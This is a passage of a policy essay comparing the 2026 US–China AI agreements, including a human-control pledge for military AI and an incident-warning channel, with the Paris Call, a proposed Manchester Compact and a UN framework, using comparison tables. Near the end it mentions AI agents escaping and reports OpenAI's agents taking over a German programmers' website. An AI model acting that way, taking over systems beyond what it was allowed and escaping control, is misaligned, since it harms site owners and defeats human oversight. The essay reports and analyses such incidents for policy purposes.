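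These are different promises. Some warships have guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for an order, because a sailor would be too slow. Putting AI in control of such a gun would break the first version of the promise but probably not the other two. None of the versions covers how closely the human has to look, so an officer who approves a list of targets without checking it still counts as involved.

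China's account doesn't contain the pledge. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. His statement could cover weapons, but Xi was saying what the countries should do, and the account doesn't record Trump's answer. It also doesn't mention the dialogue or the incident channel, though it reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

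Voice of America reported that the military agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the agreement would work by 28 November. The agreement therefore fails the first test, unlike the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. It also may not require any change in American practice, since a Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

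The accounts also differ in tone. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for human control with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Laid side by side, the accounts of the year's meetings show that the Americans usually claimed the more specific result:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
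| Beijing, May | Talks to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue, with no subject given |
| Manhattan, September | A proposal for alerts about grave incidents | Constructive exchanges; nothing about alerts |
| Washington, September | A dialogue and an incident channel | The same |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in military decisions | AI should remain under human control |

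An analyst who can find only one side's account should assume that the agreement covers no more than the vaguer version would. The two governments published matching texts only in Washington, and the channel in those texts is the year's only specific commitment that both have confirmed.

### What the talks left out

In Manhattan, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and on the equipment for making them. According to Stanciuc, Beijing has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than anything else. Then on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

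Leaving chips out of the agreement helps protect the warning channel. If the United States traded chips for warnings, China could stop warning whenever it wanted more chips, and Americans who oppose selling chips would oppose the channel too. The Incidents at Sea agreement worked partly because naval staffs kept it apart from larger quarrels. The Manhattan talks lacked that separation, because the officials discussing AI were also bargaining over tariffs and rare earths. The tariff truce now seems to depend on a fourth Trump–Xi meeting, in Miami in mid-December, and if the trade talks collapse, the AI dialogue may end too. The channel would be safer if the two countries' cyber emergency teams ran it, because they don't negotiate tariffs.

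The September texts also omit open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander list these models, along with chip controls and China's access to American models, among the issues the two countries need to address. The talks can't achieve the aim Bessent announced in May unless they cover open weights. The texts set no limit on how powerful a model either country may build.

### Four readings of the talks

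Supporters see the agreement as a useful start. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis, and the navies' annual meetings support that view. The two governments also went from a proposal to matching texts in six days, after more than two years without official talks on AI. Bessent called it very important to move from "opaque to more transparency", and even a routine monthly meeting would provide some transparency.

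Others see talk without commitment. The texts oblige the two sides to exchange views and set up a channel, but give no date for the channel. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that AI threatens both countries but saw competition as a threat to any cooperation.

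A third group values the talks as a source of intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials expect the talks to reveal China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials will presumably study the Americans in the same way. This motive may keep both sides coming to meetings when goodwill runs out, but it could also do harm. If each side suspects the other of looking for weaknesses, both will send people who know little and disclose little. And if one side learns that it is only slightly behind, it may take more risks to catch up, as the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman predicts.

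The last group worries that the United States will lose its lead. Bessent said in November that keeping ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. A warning that an agent has escaped reveals very little. The exchange on testing that Bessent had proposed ten days before those remarks could reveal more, as Bucknall and colleagues' ratings suggest. The two sides could limit this by discussing when to test and whom to tell, but not how testers get the most out of a model.

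China has a similar fear. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but says China wouldn't accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States defined alone. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange.

Based on public evidence, "talk without commitment" best describes the present position. The talks could still be useful, because every working channel began as an announcement. The first real sign of progress would be a published definition of an incident, which the two governments could agree on in Miami without negotiating over chips or tariffs. A test message sent and answered during a dispute over Taiwan would be much better evidence of progress than another summit statement.

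### Paris, Manchester and the United Nations

Other governments have tried to reach agreements that cover more countries. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a safety group complained that it was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

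On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. His office said Britain would pursue it while presiding over the G20 group of large economies in 2027. A week earlier, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight.

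The same tests give these results:

| | Shared text | Trigger | Named office | Record of use | Changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima nuclear statement, 2024 | Yes | Any decision to use a nuclear weapon | None | Outsiders can't see | Probably little |
| US–China incident channel | Nearly identical texts | Undefined | None public | None known | None known |
| Shenzhen military pledge | No | "Any" decision or only "major" ones | None public | None known | None known |
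| Paris Call | Yes | "Serious incidents" | None known | None known | Too early to tell |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| UN framework | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

The Paris Call is ahead of the Shenzhen pledge because its signers have all agreed to the same text. It also includes companies, which usually learn of an incident before any government does and can warn each other directly. But the fifth test will be hard to apply, since OpenAI and Anthropic were disclosing incidents and using outside testers before they signed. A signer that had done neither before and started after signing would be better evidence.

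The two larger plans would include the countries whose developers matter most, but they need American consent. Washington has urged the G20 to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation, and Kratsios rejects any "globalist scheme of control". Chinese commentators mostly want the opposite. Yuyuan Tantian calls for more countries to have a voice, and Cai argues that AI governance must include poorer countries rather than be a closed club. Britain's best chance may be to start with incident disclosure, which the United States has already agreed to in principle with China and which requires no global regulator.

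The details of the US–China channel also matter to countries outside it. When OpenAI's agents took over the German programmers' website, even a perfect channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped the site's owner. The two governments could agree that whichever of them learns of an escaped agent will also warn the country it has entered, through the cyber emergency teams that most countries already have. This would reveal no more than the warning they have promised each other.
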